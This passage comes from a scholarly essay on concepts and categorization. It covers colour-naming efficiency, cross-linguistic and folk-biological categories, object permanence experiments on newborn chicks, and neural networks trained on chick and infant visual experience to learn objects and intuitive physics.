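Zaslavsky and colleagues tested this with the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips, and with similar data for English. They set how much each meaning should blur into its neighbours using a standard model of colour vision, in which the distance between nearby colours tracks how different they look to people.

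All the languages came close to the best possible trade-off. To test whether almost any way of naming colours would do so, the researchers made 39 imaginary variants of each language by rotating its categories around the colour circle, which kept the number of words the same but moved the boundaries. Of the real languages, 93% were more efficient than all of their variants, and the rest were more efficient than most of theirs. The best-fitting β averaged only 1.03, so accuracy seems to carry only slightly more weight than simplicity. Small differences in β accounted for much of the variation between languages.

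The model also predicts gradual boundaries. Near the point where a new category such as blue emerges, an efficient language should have a range of colours that its speakers name inconsistently, and some languages do. As β rises, the model adds categories in roughly the order that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969: dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. The main mismatch is that the model adds yellow first, but the languages with the fewest colour words have no dominant yellow category.

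The result is good evidence that communication shapes vocabulary, but weaker evidence that practical needs do. Zaslavsky and colleagues assumed that the need to talk about any given colour is the same everywhere, whatever people's way of life, and they estimated those needs from the naming data. They checked the estimate on languages they had left out of it. The model fitted less well when they treated every colour as equally common. Edward Gibson and colleagues had earlier found that languages describe warm colours more precisely than cool ones, and attributed this to the warm colours of the objects people talk about. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) argues that the structure of human colour vision could explain that difference, but finds signs of communicative need elsewhere in the data.

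Neural networks can develop colour-naming systems similar to human ones despite lacking human biology. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (2021), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' codes balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do, and this balance depended on the networks having to use discrete symbols. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) proposes that languages become efficient because each generation both learns the words and uses them to communicate.

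*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the same account beyond colour. It examines names for household containers in Dutch and French and finds that both languages are close to the best trade-off. It also derives a sequence of efficient animal vocabularies that matches some of the ways languages tend to add animal names. But an efficient way to name things need not be how people think of them, and containers are a good example.

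### When people name things differently

In 1999 Barbara Malt and colleagues showed 60 ordinary containers to speakers of American English, Mandarin Chinese and Argentinean Spanish. English speakers mostly used seven names for them, Chinese speakers five and Spanish speakers fifteen. The most common Chinese name covered 40 of the containers, while English speakers divided most of the set among "jar", "bottle" and "container". Some categories in one language only partly overlapped with those in another, so the differences were not just a matter of one language making finer distinctions. But the three groups largely agreed when they sorted the containers by similarity.

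These speakers had different concepts if a concept is whatever a word picks out, but much the same concepts if a concept is what people use to judge that two things are alike. In the second case, each language had its own history of attaching names to those concepts. The speakers' agreement about similarity counts against the claim that language determines how people think about objects. It counts less against the claim that practical needs do, since all three groups use containers to hold and pour things.

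Imai and Gentner (1997), in *A cross-linguistic study of early word meaning*, studied a more basic distinction, between objects and substances. English grammar separates count nouns from mass nouns, so people say "two cups" but not "two sands". Quine had suggested that children learn the distinction from this grammar. Japanese grammar doesn't separate nouns this way, so on his account Japanese children should find the distinction harder. But Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke had already found in 1991 that English-speaking two-year-olds made the distinction before they seemed to know the grammar, which was evidence against Quine.

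Imai and Gentner gave English-speaking and Japanese-speaking children and adults a new word for something, then asked them to choose what else it named. One option had the same shape but was made of a different material, and the other had the same material but a different shape. For objects with a complex shape and a clear function, both groups chose the same shape, even the two-year-olds. Both groups treated substances such as sand differently from these objects. They differed most on simple solids, such as a kidney-shaped lump of wax. English speakers usually took the word to mean things of that shape, while Japanese speakers did not consistently prefer shape.

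Language had its greatest effect on things like a lump of wax, because they can count as either an object or a piece of stuff. The English speakers may have seen the wax no differently and only guessed that a new noun was a count noun, since English has so many. Imai and Mazuka (2007), in *Language-Relative Construal of Individuation Constrained by Universal Ontology*, conclude that all people share the distinction between objects and substances, but that language influences how they apply it. Consistent with this, *Making an Ontology* reports that children learning Korean, Japanese, English and Spanish all tend to name rigid things by shape and nonsolid substances by material.

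### How many concepts of a finch?

People who speak the same language also differ in their concepts. Marti and colleagues recruited 1,799 Americans and assigned each of them one animal or one politician. A person assigned "finch" might have to say whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Everyone answered 36 such questions twice, and the two answers matched in 88% of cases, so people were not just guessing. But two people chosen at random agreed only half of the time.

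When the researchers grouped people by their answers, allowing for this inconsistency, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept in the sample and 9 to 19 versions of each politician concept. They estimated that at least ten to thirty versions of even a common noun's meaning exist in the population. The chance that two random people shared the same version ranged from about 14% to 70%, depending on the animal. Participants typically guessed that about two-thirds of people would agree with their answer, even when almost nobody did.

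In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about which of 105 features applied to an animal or politician. Nearly all agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The answers produced similar numbers of versions to the first experiment, so the result does not depend on asking about whales and finches.

Whether people have different concepts depends on what counts as having the same concept. Nobody in either experiment had to identify a finch, so people in different groups might still agree about which birds are finches. Marti and colleagues also acknowledge that people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may mean different things by "graceful". On the other hand, they asked about only ten animals, and more questions would probably have revealed more differences. The study shows that people's knowledge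 about a kind varies a lot, but not that they disagree about which animals belong to it.

### Animals and plants that everyone names

Anthropologists have studied the second question by asking people in different societies to name local plants and animals. The biologist Ernst Mayr, who collected birds in New Guinea in 1928, recalled that the local people had 136 names for the 137 species he could distinguish. This is one man's recollection, but Brent Berlin found a similar pattern in years of work with Tzeltal Maya communities in southern Mexico. In *Ethnobiological Classification* (1992), he argued that people everywhere arrange living things in a shallow hierarchy. The groups at its centre, such as oaks and robins, often match a biologist's species or genus. Berlin called these groups folk generics.

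Practical needs don't easily explain this agreement. Berlin pointed out that people name many plants and animals they have no particular use for, and concluded that some groups are so distinct that anyone who looks carefully will notice them. The anthropologist Eugene Hunn replied that usefulness still helps determine which species people name and how finely they divide them. Both can be right, since a farmer may notice that two kinds of weed differ but have no reason to name either.

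Scott Atran also thinks the groups are universal, but he attributes this partly to a built-in way of thinking about living things, which includes the assumption that each kind has its own essence. With Alejandro López, Douglas Medin and others, he asked Itza' Maya people in Guatemala and students in Michigan to sort their local mammals. The results, published in 1997, showed that both groups' sortings largely matched scientific taxonomy. But the two groups reasoned from their categories differently. The students thought a disease found in two very different mammals was more likely to affect all mammals, whereas the Itza' often considered how a disease would spread in the forest.

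Another study from 1997, by John Coley, Medin and Atran, helps to distinguish how people name things from how they think about them. City-dwelling students often call an oak a "tree", and Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggested that "tree" was their basic level. The Itza' use more specific names. But when the researchers asked how widely a newly discovered property would apply, both groups were much more confident in generalising to all oaks than to all trees. The students, many of whom could not have told an oak from an elm, therefore expected oaks to have more in common than their everyday words suggest.

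Medin and colleagues found a similar split among people who work with trees. Landscape workers sorted trees by their uses, such as suitability for planting along a street. But when they predicted which trees would share a disease, they did not rely on these groups, and genus better predicted their answers. Their jobs had given them a new way to sort trees without replacing the one they used for biological predictions.

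### Clear cases and boundaries

Much of the disagreement described here is about boundaries. In 1973 the linguist William Labov asked people to name drawings of vessels that ranged from cups to bowls. They agreed about typical cups, but as the drawings became wider, more of them said "bowl". They switched to "bowl" at narrower widths when he asked them to imagine that the vessel contained mashed potatoes. A practical purpose can therefore move the boundary between cups and bowls without changing what counts as a typical cup. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg found in 1978 that people disagreed about borderline members of a category, and often changed their minds when asked again later.

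Those who think that the world favours certain latents can explain this pattern by gaps between kinds. No animal alive today falls between dogs and cats, so people have no occasion to disagree about where one kind ends. But manufacturers can make a container of any shape between a jar and a bottle, so speakers of each language have to choose where to separate the two. Dedre Gentner has similarly argued that nouns for concrete things vary less between languages than verbs do, because these nouns refer to clusters of properties that perception already separates, while verbs pick out relations between things. Medin, Lynch and Solomon think the evidence mostly supports her argument.

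Those who emphasise language and needs can reply that boundary cases are common. Many of the things people make, and much of what they do to one another, do not divide naturally into separate groups. Lawyers argue about what counts as a vegetable or a weapon because the answer has practical consequences. The evidence best fits a version of the view in which needs and words set boundaries where there are no clear natural ones, and add categories such as "things to save from a fire" that match no natural division. Anyone who defends the stronger version, in which needs and words also create the division between dogs and cats, has to explain why the Itza' and students in Michigan arrived at much the same groups.

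However, agreement about clear cases sometimes comes from human perception rather than from the world. The spectrum of light has no gap between yellow and green, but speakers of unrelated languages tend to choose similar colours as the best examples of their colour words, because human eyes and brains respond to light in much the same way. A creature with different eyes might sort animals as people do but sort colours quite differently.

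## Does the object concept exist before visual experience?

If evolution supplied the expectation that hidden objects continue to exist, an animal could have it the first time it sees something go out of sight. If animals learn the expectation from experience, they should lack it at first, and those raised where hidden objects behave strangely should come to expect strange behaviour.

Only an early success would be decisive, because an expectation that appears before the relevant experience can't have come from it. An expectation that appears later could be learned, or it could simply mature late, as adult teeth do.

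Experiments with four-month-olds cannot show whether the object concept exists before visual experience, because researchers don't control what the infants have already seen. *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment in which infants of this age watched something pass behind two narrow screens. In one event, it crossed the gap between the screens. In the other, it disappeared behind the first screen and emerged from behind the second without crossing the gap. The infants' later looking times suggested that they took the second event to involve two objects. But they may have learned to do this from four months of visual experience, which would have included seeing people walk past doorways.

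### Raising chicks in a virtual world

Most animals are also poorly suited to testing whether the object concept exists before visual experience. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* notes that monkeys, rats and pigeons need parental care, so their young grow up seeing a caregiver, which is itself an object that comes and goes. A chick can walk on its first day and needs no parent to feed it. It also imprints, becoming attached to a conspicuous moving thing it sees early in life, usually its mother, and trying to stay close to it. A chick whose only companion is a shape on a monitor will follow that shape, so researchers can hide it and record where the chick goes to find it.

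For *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues, including Spelke, hatched 16 chicks in darkness. The researchers wore night-vision goggles to carry each chick to its own white plastic chamber, which had monitors on two opposite walls. The chamber contained no solid objects. The food was loose grain in transparent troughs, because a heap of grain does not keep a fixed shape.

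Eight of the chicks spent four days with a red, three-lobed shape that moved around an otherwise empty virtual room, where nothing ever passed in front of it. From the fifth day, a chick could start a test by walking up to the shape. Two screens then rose from the virtual floor, one on each side of the shape. In the easier test, the shape moved behind one of the screens. In the harder one, a screen slid across to cover the shape and then slid back, taking the shape with it. The shape stayed hidden for two minutes while a camera tracked how long the chick stood near each screen.

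The other eight chicks grew up watching the shape go behind one of two screens, which dropped after up to 20 seconds. Four of these chicks always saw the shape where it had gone, while the other four always saw it behind the opposite screen, which it could not have reached by any continuous path. Both patterns were perfectly predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events. In the tests the screens stayed up, so the chicks never found out whether they had chosen correctly.

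| What the chicks grew up with | Test | Chicks that favoured the screen an adult would choose |
|---|---|---|
| A shape that was never hidden | Shape moves behind a screen | 8 of 8 |
| A shape that was never hidden | Screen covers the shape and carries it aside | 7 of 8 |
| A shape that reappeared where it had gone | Shape moves behind a screen | 4 of 4 |
| A shape that reappeared behind the other screen | Shape moves behind a screen | 4 of 4 |

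These figures are for the first minute of hiding, and the preference weakened in the second. The chicks from the teleporting world behaved almost exactly like those from the normal one. Each group had only four chicks, but each chick completed more than a thousand trials on average, enough to test every animal separately. The paper is a preprint from February 2024, and no other laboratory appears to have repeated the teleporting experiment. The result with shapes that were never hidden is better supported, because Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues found in 1998 that five-day-old chicks could find a hidden imprinted object.

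### Other explanations for the chicks' choices

Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching. However, the chicks had been able to see for four days before the first test. The shape had always moved smoothly while visible, so they could have learned that a thing will be near where it was a moment ago, then applied that rule to the screens. Each time a chick looked away and back, it would also have found the shape roughly where it should be, even in the teleporting world. Earlier work in the same laboratory fits this reading, because chicks raised with an object that visibly jumps from place to place later do badly on permanence tests, so normal experience matters in some way.

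A learner who adapted freely would also have learned to go to the opposite screen, but none of the four chicks did. To defend the learned view, an empiricist would have to assume that chicks have a bias towards continuity so strong that thousands of counterexamples do not change it. Such a bias is hard to distinguish from the continuity rule that Spelke attributes to infants.

Alternatively, the chicks may not represent a hidden object at all. Steven Byrnes (2024), in the LessWrong post *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*, suggests that the behaviour comes from the optic tectum (called the superior colliculus in mammals), an old part of the brain that steers the eyes and body. It might keep a map that estimates where something worth approaching could be. When part of the scene moved, the estimate for that part would move with it. A chick guided by this map would go to the screen where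 the shape had vanished, and would keep doing so whatever it saw, because the rule behind the map does not change with experience. It would also pass the harder test, since its estimate would move with the sliding screen.

Byrnes calls this a hunch. If he is right, evolution built in something that works only because objects persist, but it is closer to a reflex than to a concept. A chick drawn to movement would also pass the harder test, because the correct screen is the only one that moves.

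A 2011 experiment by Cinzia Chiandetti and Vallortigara is harder to explain away. Chicks chose between two screens that differed in height, width or slant. Only one screen could have hidden the object they had imprinted on, and the chicks preferred that screen. A map of promising places would not be enough to produce this preference, because it contains no information about whether the object would fit behind a given screen.

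### Networks trained on what the chicks saw

The same laboratory has produced some of the best evidence for learning. In 2013 Justin Wood reported raising 35 chicks, each with a single virtual object that turned back and forth through only 60 degrees. In their second week, the chicks chose between an unfamiliar object and their own, which was shown from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. They did well at picking their own object, even when its new view differed more from what they had seen before than the unfamiliar object did. Wood concluded that the newborn brain already has the machinery for recognising objects from new viewpoints.

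Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested that conclusion with "digital twins" of the chicks. They built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine, had a simulated animal move through it, and recorded 80,000 small images from its point of view. They estimated that a real chick sees that many in about four hours. At ten images a second, a four-month-old infant would have seen about 36 million in roughly a thousand waking hours. They then trained neural networks on the simulated chick's images, without labels for what the images showed.

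The networks most like an animal learned from the timing of images. Each network turned an image into a list of numbers, and training made the lists more similar for images that occurred within about 300 milliseconds of each other and less similar for the rest. This helps with recognition because successive glimpses usually show the same thing from slightly different angles. A small network of this sort scored 52.5% before training, barely better than guessing, and 77.2% afterwards. Transformers, a general-purpose type of network with no built-in assumptions about how images are laid out, matched the chicks or did better. Most of the networks that learned from timing also did poorly on the same views as the chicks.

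These scores came from a simple classifier the researchers trained on labelled images of both objects, whereas each chick had seen only one object before its tests. To make the comparison fairer, they also measured how accurately each time-based network reconstructed images after training on the familiar object alone. Most networks reconstructed the familiar object better than the new one. Wood, one of the researchers, now thinks his original conclusion needs revising, and that newborns start with a general ability to learn from change over time.

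Recognition also depends on what sort of object a chick grows up with. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with objects that had surfaces learned to recognise them, but chicks raised with line drawings of the same objects did not. In *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, transformers trained on the chicks' visual input also failed with line drawings, while convolutional networks, whose design includes assumptions about space, succeeded. Transformers are therefore the better model of the chick in at least one respect.

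*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025) tested whether transformers could group new objects by shape, rather than only recognise a familiar one. Untrained transformers grouped the objects by colour. After training on images seen by a simulated animal in a chamber with one object, all but the smallest grouped them by shape. They failed to learn this when the researchers shuffled the order of the images, and did much worse when the simulated animal kept its head still. Networks trained on video from people's head cameras kept grouping by colour unless the researchers weakened the colour information, either by altering some of the images or by filtering all of them through an artificial retina that kept colour only near the centre of gaze.

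Networks have done worse when they control a body. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* reports that every real chick recognised its object against new backgrounds, while none of the artificial chicks did. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) also found that chicks did much better than machines that had to learn by moving around. In the more successful studies, a programmed camera collected the images, so the networks did not have to control where it moved or pointed.

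### Recognising an object and expecting it to persist

One laboratory has argued both that object permanence develops before hatching and that object recognition can be learned in hours. Both can be true because the two abilities require different things. To recognise a ball from behind, a learner has to relate its current view of the ball to earlier views, which ordinary looking provides in plenty. But the learner can only expect the ball to be behind the sofa if it keeps representing the ball when the light reaching its eyes carries no trace of it.

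The digital-twin networks could not have done this, no matter what they had learned. They encode one image at a time and carry nothing over to the next, so they cannot represent that an object is still there once a screen covers it. Their success is therefore no evidence either way about object permanence. A fairer comparison would be to train a network with memory on thousands of teleporting events, then check which screen it predicts. A network that learned freely should predict the opposite screen, since the rule had no exceptions. If it did, the chicks would have a constraint that the network lacked.

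### Newborn infants and the partly hidden rod

Human newborns can't walk to a screen, so the closest evidence about them comes from the rod-and-block display. Alan Slater and colleagues reported in 1990 that newborns respond to it as if they had seen two separate pieces of rod. Two-month-olds perceive one rod, but only if the block hides less of it than usual.

Infants might learn to join the pieces during their first two months, but their eyesight also improves then. Before about seven weeks, they have trouble telling which way a pattern is moving, so they may not notice that the two ends of the rod move together. Eloisa Valenza and colleagues avoided this problem in 2006 by making the rod jump from one position to another instead of sliding. Newborns then looked longer at the broken rod, as older infants do. Valenza and Hermann Bulf reported a similar result with newborns in 2011, using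 a display in which the block was an illusion created by a few fragments.

If these results hold up, infants can see the visible parts of an object as connected within days of birth, and the usual failure reflects poor perception of motion. But the results come from one research group and a few unusual displays, while the failures with sliding rods are well established. The experiments also don't test object permanence, because part of the rod is always in view. A newborn could see the two ends as connected and still lose track of a rod that disappeared completely.

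### People who gain sight late

Some people are born blind and gain sight years later, when they are old enough to describe what they see. Project Prakash, which Pawan Sinha of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded in the 2000s, treats curable blindness in India and studies how its patients learn to see.

In 2009 Yuri Ostrovsky, Sinha and colleagues described three patients, aged 7 to 29, whom they had tested after treatment. When two outlined shapes overlapped, the patients took the overlap for a third object. They described a shaded cube as several objects, one for each visible face. They divided images wherever the colour or brightness changed. When the shapes moved, the patients did far better, because the parts of each shape moved together. They were also more likely to recognise pictures of things that normally move. In follow-up tests about 10 to 18 months after treatment,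 they could separate stationary shapes as well.

The patients depended on motion much as four-month-olds do with the rod and block, which suggests that common motion is the first cue to work and may help people learn the others. But these patients can't show whether the object concept exists before experience, because they already had it. They had handled cups and chairs for years and knew that a cup stays on the table when nobody is touching it, but they lacked a way to find such objects in an image. Years of blindness may also have changed their brains, and many patients still see poorly after treatment, so their difficulties may not match those of a healthy newborn.

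### What carries over from chicks to infants

Pandey and colleagues argue that chicks can teach us about people because birds and mammals process sensory input with similar circuits, though birds arrange theirs in clusters and mammals in layers. This makes the comparison reasonable but doesn't guarantee that both start life with the same expectations. A chick has to follow its mother soon after hatching and could die if it forgot her whenever she stepped behind a bush. A human newborn can't follow anyone, so it has more time to learn.

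Chicks often do better than human infants on similar tests. Lucia Regolin and Vallortigara reported in 1995 that chicks that had imprinted on a partly hidden triangle later preferred a complete triangle to a fragmented one. A year later, Stephen Lea, Slater and Catriona Ryan found that chicks also perceive a partly hidden rod as one object, whereas newborn infants normally don't.

Chicks and humans also seem to differ in how they connect touch and sight. Queen Mary University of London's *Chicks prove vision and touch linked at birth* reports that newly hatched chicks recognised by sight objects they had only touched. Richard Held, Sinha and colleagues reported in 2011 that five newly sighted patients in India could not reliably do this, although they improved within days. The patients had been blind for at least eight years, so the comparison is far from exact.

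The chick experiments therefore make it hard to argue that every animal must watch things disappear and return before it can expect objects to persist. They don't establish that human infants have this expectation at birth, and Wood and colleagues leave open whether it extends to animals that mature more slowly.

### Whether activity before birth counts as experience

Even a chick that hatches in darkness has already had activity in its retinas, as mice do before they can see. This activity spreads in waves that resemble moving objects, because each wave has an edge, holds together and travels along a connected path. Wood and colleagues suggest that these waves might train the developing brain to expect continuous objects. The brain might then become less able to change, which would explain why thousands of teleporting events had no effect.

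Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested part of this idea in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*. They simulated retinal waves with settings based on recordings from chicks and trained transformers on up to 160,000 of the resulting images. The early layers became sensitive to the angle of edges and the later layers to shape, as in newborn visual systems. Later layers also responded to larger areas of the image. None of this happened when they scrambled the order of the images.

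The result for edges is convincing, and other researchers had obtained something similar with simpler methods. The result for shape is less convincing, because the researchers measured sensitivity to shape by whether a network grouped objects by shape or by colour, and retinal waves contain no information about colour. Networks trained on ordinary video also switch to shape when researchers weaken the colour, so the missing colour may explain much of the change. These networks also have no more memory than the digital twins, and nobody tested whether they could keep track of anything hidden.

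If retinal waves did turn out to teach object permanence, Pandey and colleagues would count this as learning, since a general learner would have adapted to its input. Under Spelke's definition it would be innate, because the animal would already have the expectation when it first encountered objects. They would disagree only about what to call the process. It would still be unclear how much the genes contribute by producing waves of that particular form. If evolution shaped the waves because they prepare a brain for solid, persisting things, it built in the training input instead of the concept. If any spreading activity would do, the general learning mechanism explains more of the result.

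## Can a general learner find objects in what a child sees?

Researchers cannot raise a child in an empty virtual room, but they can film what a child sees at home and train a model on the video. If a model without a built-in object concept learns to find objects in that video, the video must contain enough information to learn them from. That would partly answer Sloutsky, who asked nativists how anyone knows that the environment gives a child too little information.

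### What a head camera records

SAYCam is a set of recordings from three children who each wore a head camera for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) puts its length at 472 hours. BabyView is newer and larger, with 868 hours from 34 children, most between about five months and three years old. Its camera also takes in more of the scene from top to bottom, which makes the things people are talking about more likely to be in the picture, according to *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025). Researchers use both collections to study word learning as well as vision.

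A young child is awake for roughly 70 hours a week, so filming for two of them captures about 3% of what she sees. The recordings also leave out touch and action. A camera doesn't register the weight of a cup or the feel of its far side. It records the view shifting when the child turns her head, but not her decision to turn it, so a model has to work out from the pixels whether the room or the camera moved. BabyView includes readings from a motion sensor, but the models discussed here learned from images alone.

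A head camera also points where the head points, which is not always where the child is looking. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of infants' and children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the image. The centre is therefore a fair guide to where a child is looking, but that area can easily contain a cup, a spoon and a hand. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) compared head-camera video cropped around the points where toddlers looked with video cropped at random points, and found that the video cropped around their gaze was better for learning about objects.

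### Predicting one frame from another

In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (April 2026), Aw, Kotar and colleagues at Stanford University describe a model that learns from such video without labels. They call it the Zero-shot World Model, where "zero-shot" means performing a task without training on examples of it.

The model learns from pairs of frames taken between 150 and 450 milliseconds apart. It divides each frame into 1,024 square patches. It receives all of the first frame and a random 10% of the second, about 102 patches, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted and real pixels.

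Suppose a ball covers 100 patches and rolls to the left. About ten of its patches are visible in the second frame. These scattered patches are enough to show how far the ball has moved but too few to show what it looks like, so the network has to take its colour and markings from the first frame. The network therefore learns to get appearance from the first frame and motion from the second, although its designers never specify which pixels belong to which object.

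To test how informative a few patches are, Aw and colleagues withheld a fifth of the second frame from the network and measured the error on that part alone. Showing the network just ten patches from elsewhere in the frame cut the error by 65%, and showing it 10% of the patches cut the error by about 90%.

### Nudging a patch to find an object

The trained network produces pictures. To get outlines of objects from it, researchers need a readout, a procedure that extracts an answer from a model's internal state. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), an early study with SAYCam, trained networks on unlabelled images but needed labelled ones to test what the networks had learned. Children aren't given labelled outlines, so Aw and colleagues designed a readout that works without them.

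The procedure starts with a still image as the first frame. It copies a patch from the object of interest into an otherwise blank second frame, shifted by 25 to 35 pixels, and the network fills in the rest. If the patch came from a ball on a carpet, the network draws the whole ball in its new place and keeps the carpet where it was, because things in its training videos moved that way. The procedure then marks every pixel that moved more than a set amount. It repeats the shift in eight directions and combines the results into one outline.

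A displaced patch could also mean that the camera has turned, in which case the whole picture should shift. To rule this out, the procedure shows the network the corners of the image in their original positions. Aw and colleagues argue that a child has an equivalent signal, since she can tell from her sense of balance and her brain's motor commands whether her head is moving.

The procedure uses a simpler readout to find which pixels have moved. It adds a white dot at some point in the first frame, runs the network with and without the dot, and finds where in the second frame the two predictions differ most. The same method gives relative depth when the two frames come from side-by-side cameras, like a pair of eyes, because nearby points shift more between the frames than distant ones do.

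### How well the model finds objects

Aw and colleagues tested the outlines on 547 photographs of everyday scenes and robots at work. The score is the area that the model's outline and the correct one share, divided by the total area they cover together. If two outlines are the same size and each covers two-thirds of the other, the score is 0.5.

They compared the model with Mask2Former and SAM2, two systems trained on outlines that people had drawn. They also trained two other general learners, DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2, on BabyView. DINOv3 learns to give similar internal descriptions to different views of the same image, and V-JEPA 2 learns to predict its own descriptions of hidden parts of a video. For these two, the readout grouped patches with similar descriptions.

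| Model | Training data | Outline score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot World Model | BabyView, 868 hours | 0.50 |
| Zero-shot World Model | Varied video, about 7,000 hours | 0.61 |
| DINOv3 | BabyView | 0.48 |
| V-JEPA 2 | BabyView | 0.37 |
| Mask2Former, best version | Outlines drawn by people | 0.51 |
| SAM2 | Outlines drawn by people | 0.62 |

The model trained on children's video did about as well as the best version of Mask2Former. But DINOv3 was close behind, and it scored 0.52 with sharper images. The comparison slightly favours DINOv3, because the researchers used the correct outlines to choose the similarity threshold that gave it the best score. Even so, predicting motion is evidently not the only way to find objects in what children see.

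The smaller of two versions of the model correctly judged which of two points was further away 94% of the time, and the larger did so 89% of the time. BabyView's cameras have a single lens, so the network had never trained on paired views. Presumably it processed the second view as the next moment in a video from a moving camera.

The test of physical events used 100 pairs of frames in which a hand moved one or two objects on a table. The network received the first frame, the hand's new position and some fixed patches at the border. It had to predict, for instance, that a whole object would move when the hand moved part of it, or that an object would fall when the hand took away its support. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to what happened than to the first frame. The larger model was right 95% of the time, while V-JEPA 2 trained on the same video was right 37%. This measure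 is lenient, since a blurred object in roughly the right place would pass. On a stricter measure of how things moved, the model scored 98% on objects moving as a whole, but only 83% to 84% on the two types of support.

The researchers also trained the model on 132 hours of video from one child, recorded between the ages of 9 and 30 months. It performed similarly on most tasks, even after a single pass through the video in chronological order, so its performance on those tasks doesn't depend on combining the experience of many children.

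Its abilities emerged at different rates. Depth reached 80% of its eventual improvement after 4.6% of training, physical events after 8.7%, tracking points between frames after 17.4%, and object outlines only after about 70%. If the whole run represents 95 days of waking experience, as Aw and colleagues estimate, these points are at about 4, 8, 17 and 66 days. The order depends partly on how the abilities are measured, so it may not mean that the learner could predict what pushed objects do long before it could tell where they end. The score for physical events soon approaches its maximum, while the score for outlines keeps rising until the end of training. With a threshold of 50% instead of 80%, tracking comes before physical events.

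### How much the readout contributes

A good result could come from what the network learned or from the method used to extract it. To separate the two, Aw and colleagues tested each of two training methods with each of two readouts, using the smaller model and the same children's video. The alternative training method hid 90% of both frames, so neither showed the whole scene. The alternative readout matched patches whose internal descriptions in the network were similar.

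| Training | Readout | Tracking | Depth | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frame fully visible | Change the input and compare | 0.62 | 94% | 0.50 |
| First frame fully visible | Match similar patches | 0.53 | 87% | 0.42 |
| 90% of both frames hidden | Change the input and compare | 0.54 | 72% | 0.48 |
| 90% of both frames hidden | Match similar patches | 0.34 | 70% | 0.38 |

The original combination of training and readout did best on every task. Training made the larger difference for depth. For outlines, which matter most here, changing the readout lowered the score by 0.08, while changing the training lowered it by less than 0.02. Finding outlines therefore depended more on the readout procedure the designers wrote than on the separation of appearance from motion in training. Training still matters, because a third training method, which hid 45% of both frames, lowered the outline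 score to 0.21.

### Architectural nativism

Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism", a term from Jeffrey Elman and colleagues' *Rethinking Innateness* (1996). On this view, the learner starts with a small fixed scaffold, consisting of the network's design, its learning rule and its readouts, and learns everything else, including what things look like and how they move. The readouts are short enough that they could fit into a genome, so evolution might have wired them into the brain, but Aw and colleagues also allow that children might learn them or assemble them when needed. They believe their results challenge nativists who credit infants with extensive innate concepts.

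How much this differs from Spelke's view depends on the steps used to read out an object's outline. "Move one part and see what moves with it" is as close to her cohesion rule as grouping by common motion is. A learner born with that procedure would already have a test for where an object ends, though it would not know where any particular object ends. The general method of changing one thing and comparing the predictions is not specific to objects, as an empiricist could point out, because it also yields depth and tracking. But the designers still had to specify different steps for each task.

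The readout does not include hidden objects, and like the digital twins of the chicks, the model has no memory to track them. Aw and colleagues chose not to test object permanence because they think such tests mostly measure working memory. This is a good reason to study the two abilities separately, but the model has still learned only part of the object concept. It also cannot group different dogs under one name. Aw and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

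### Testing models with impossible events

Other researchers have tested models that process longer clips. Many of them use Meta's V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They use violation-of-expectation tests, in which a model is given two matching videos, one possible and one impossible, and is right if its prediction error is larger for the impossible one. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

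*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a demanding set of these videos, with realistic lighting, moving cameras and things that go out of sight. It covers permanence, continuity, solidity and whether objects keep their properties. Each scene has four versions. In one example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either carries straight on or changes direction. Carrying straight on is impossible with the obstacle and changing direction is impossible without it, so a model can't succeed just because it predicts one movement more easily.

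People judged 96% of the videos correctly. V-JEPA 2 scored only 57.5%, and that was the best of about a dozen runs, as reported by Bordes and colleagues. V-JEPA had scored 98.3% on the original IntPhys videos, which show much simpler scenes.

Su and colleagues asked whether training on video closer to what a child sees would help. V-JEPA scored 50% on IntPhys 2 when trained on SAYCam, and 54% when trained instead on 128 hours of online tutorials. In their tests, V-JEPA 2 scored 52% after training on more than 1.73 million hours of video, over 3,600 times as much as SAYCam. A network trained to predict SAYCam's pixels scored 53%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount or type of video may not be enough, and suggest that models also need information about a child's movements and actions.

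Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, since none of the models received any record of actions. All four also scored so close to chance that the benchmark could hardly show whether one source of video was better than another. Su and colleagues acknowledge that SAYCam contains far less than a child sees.

### Whether the error falls on the violation

Most such tests average a model's error over the whole picture, so a model could get a pair right for the wrong reason. If a ball vanishes on the left but the model's error rises because of a change on the right, the average error is still higher for the impossible video. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) therefore marked the patches where the object's outline differs between the two videos and compared the error there with the average over the whole picture.

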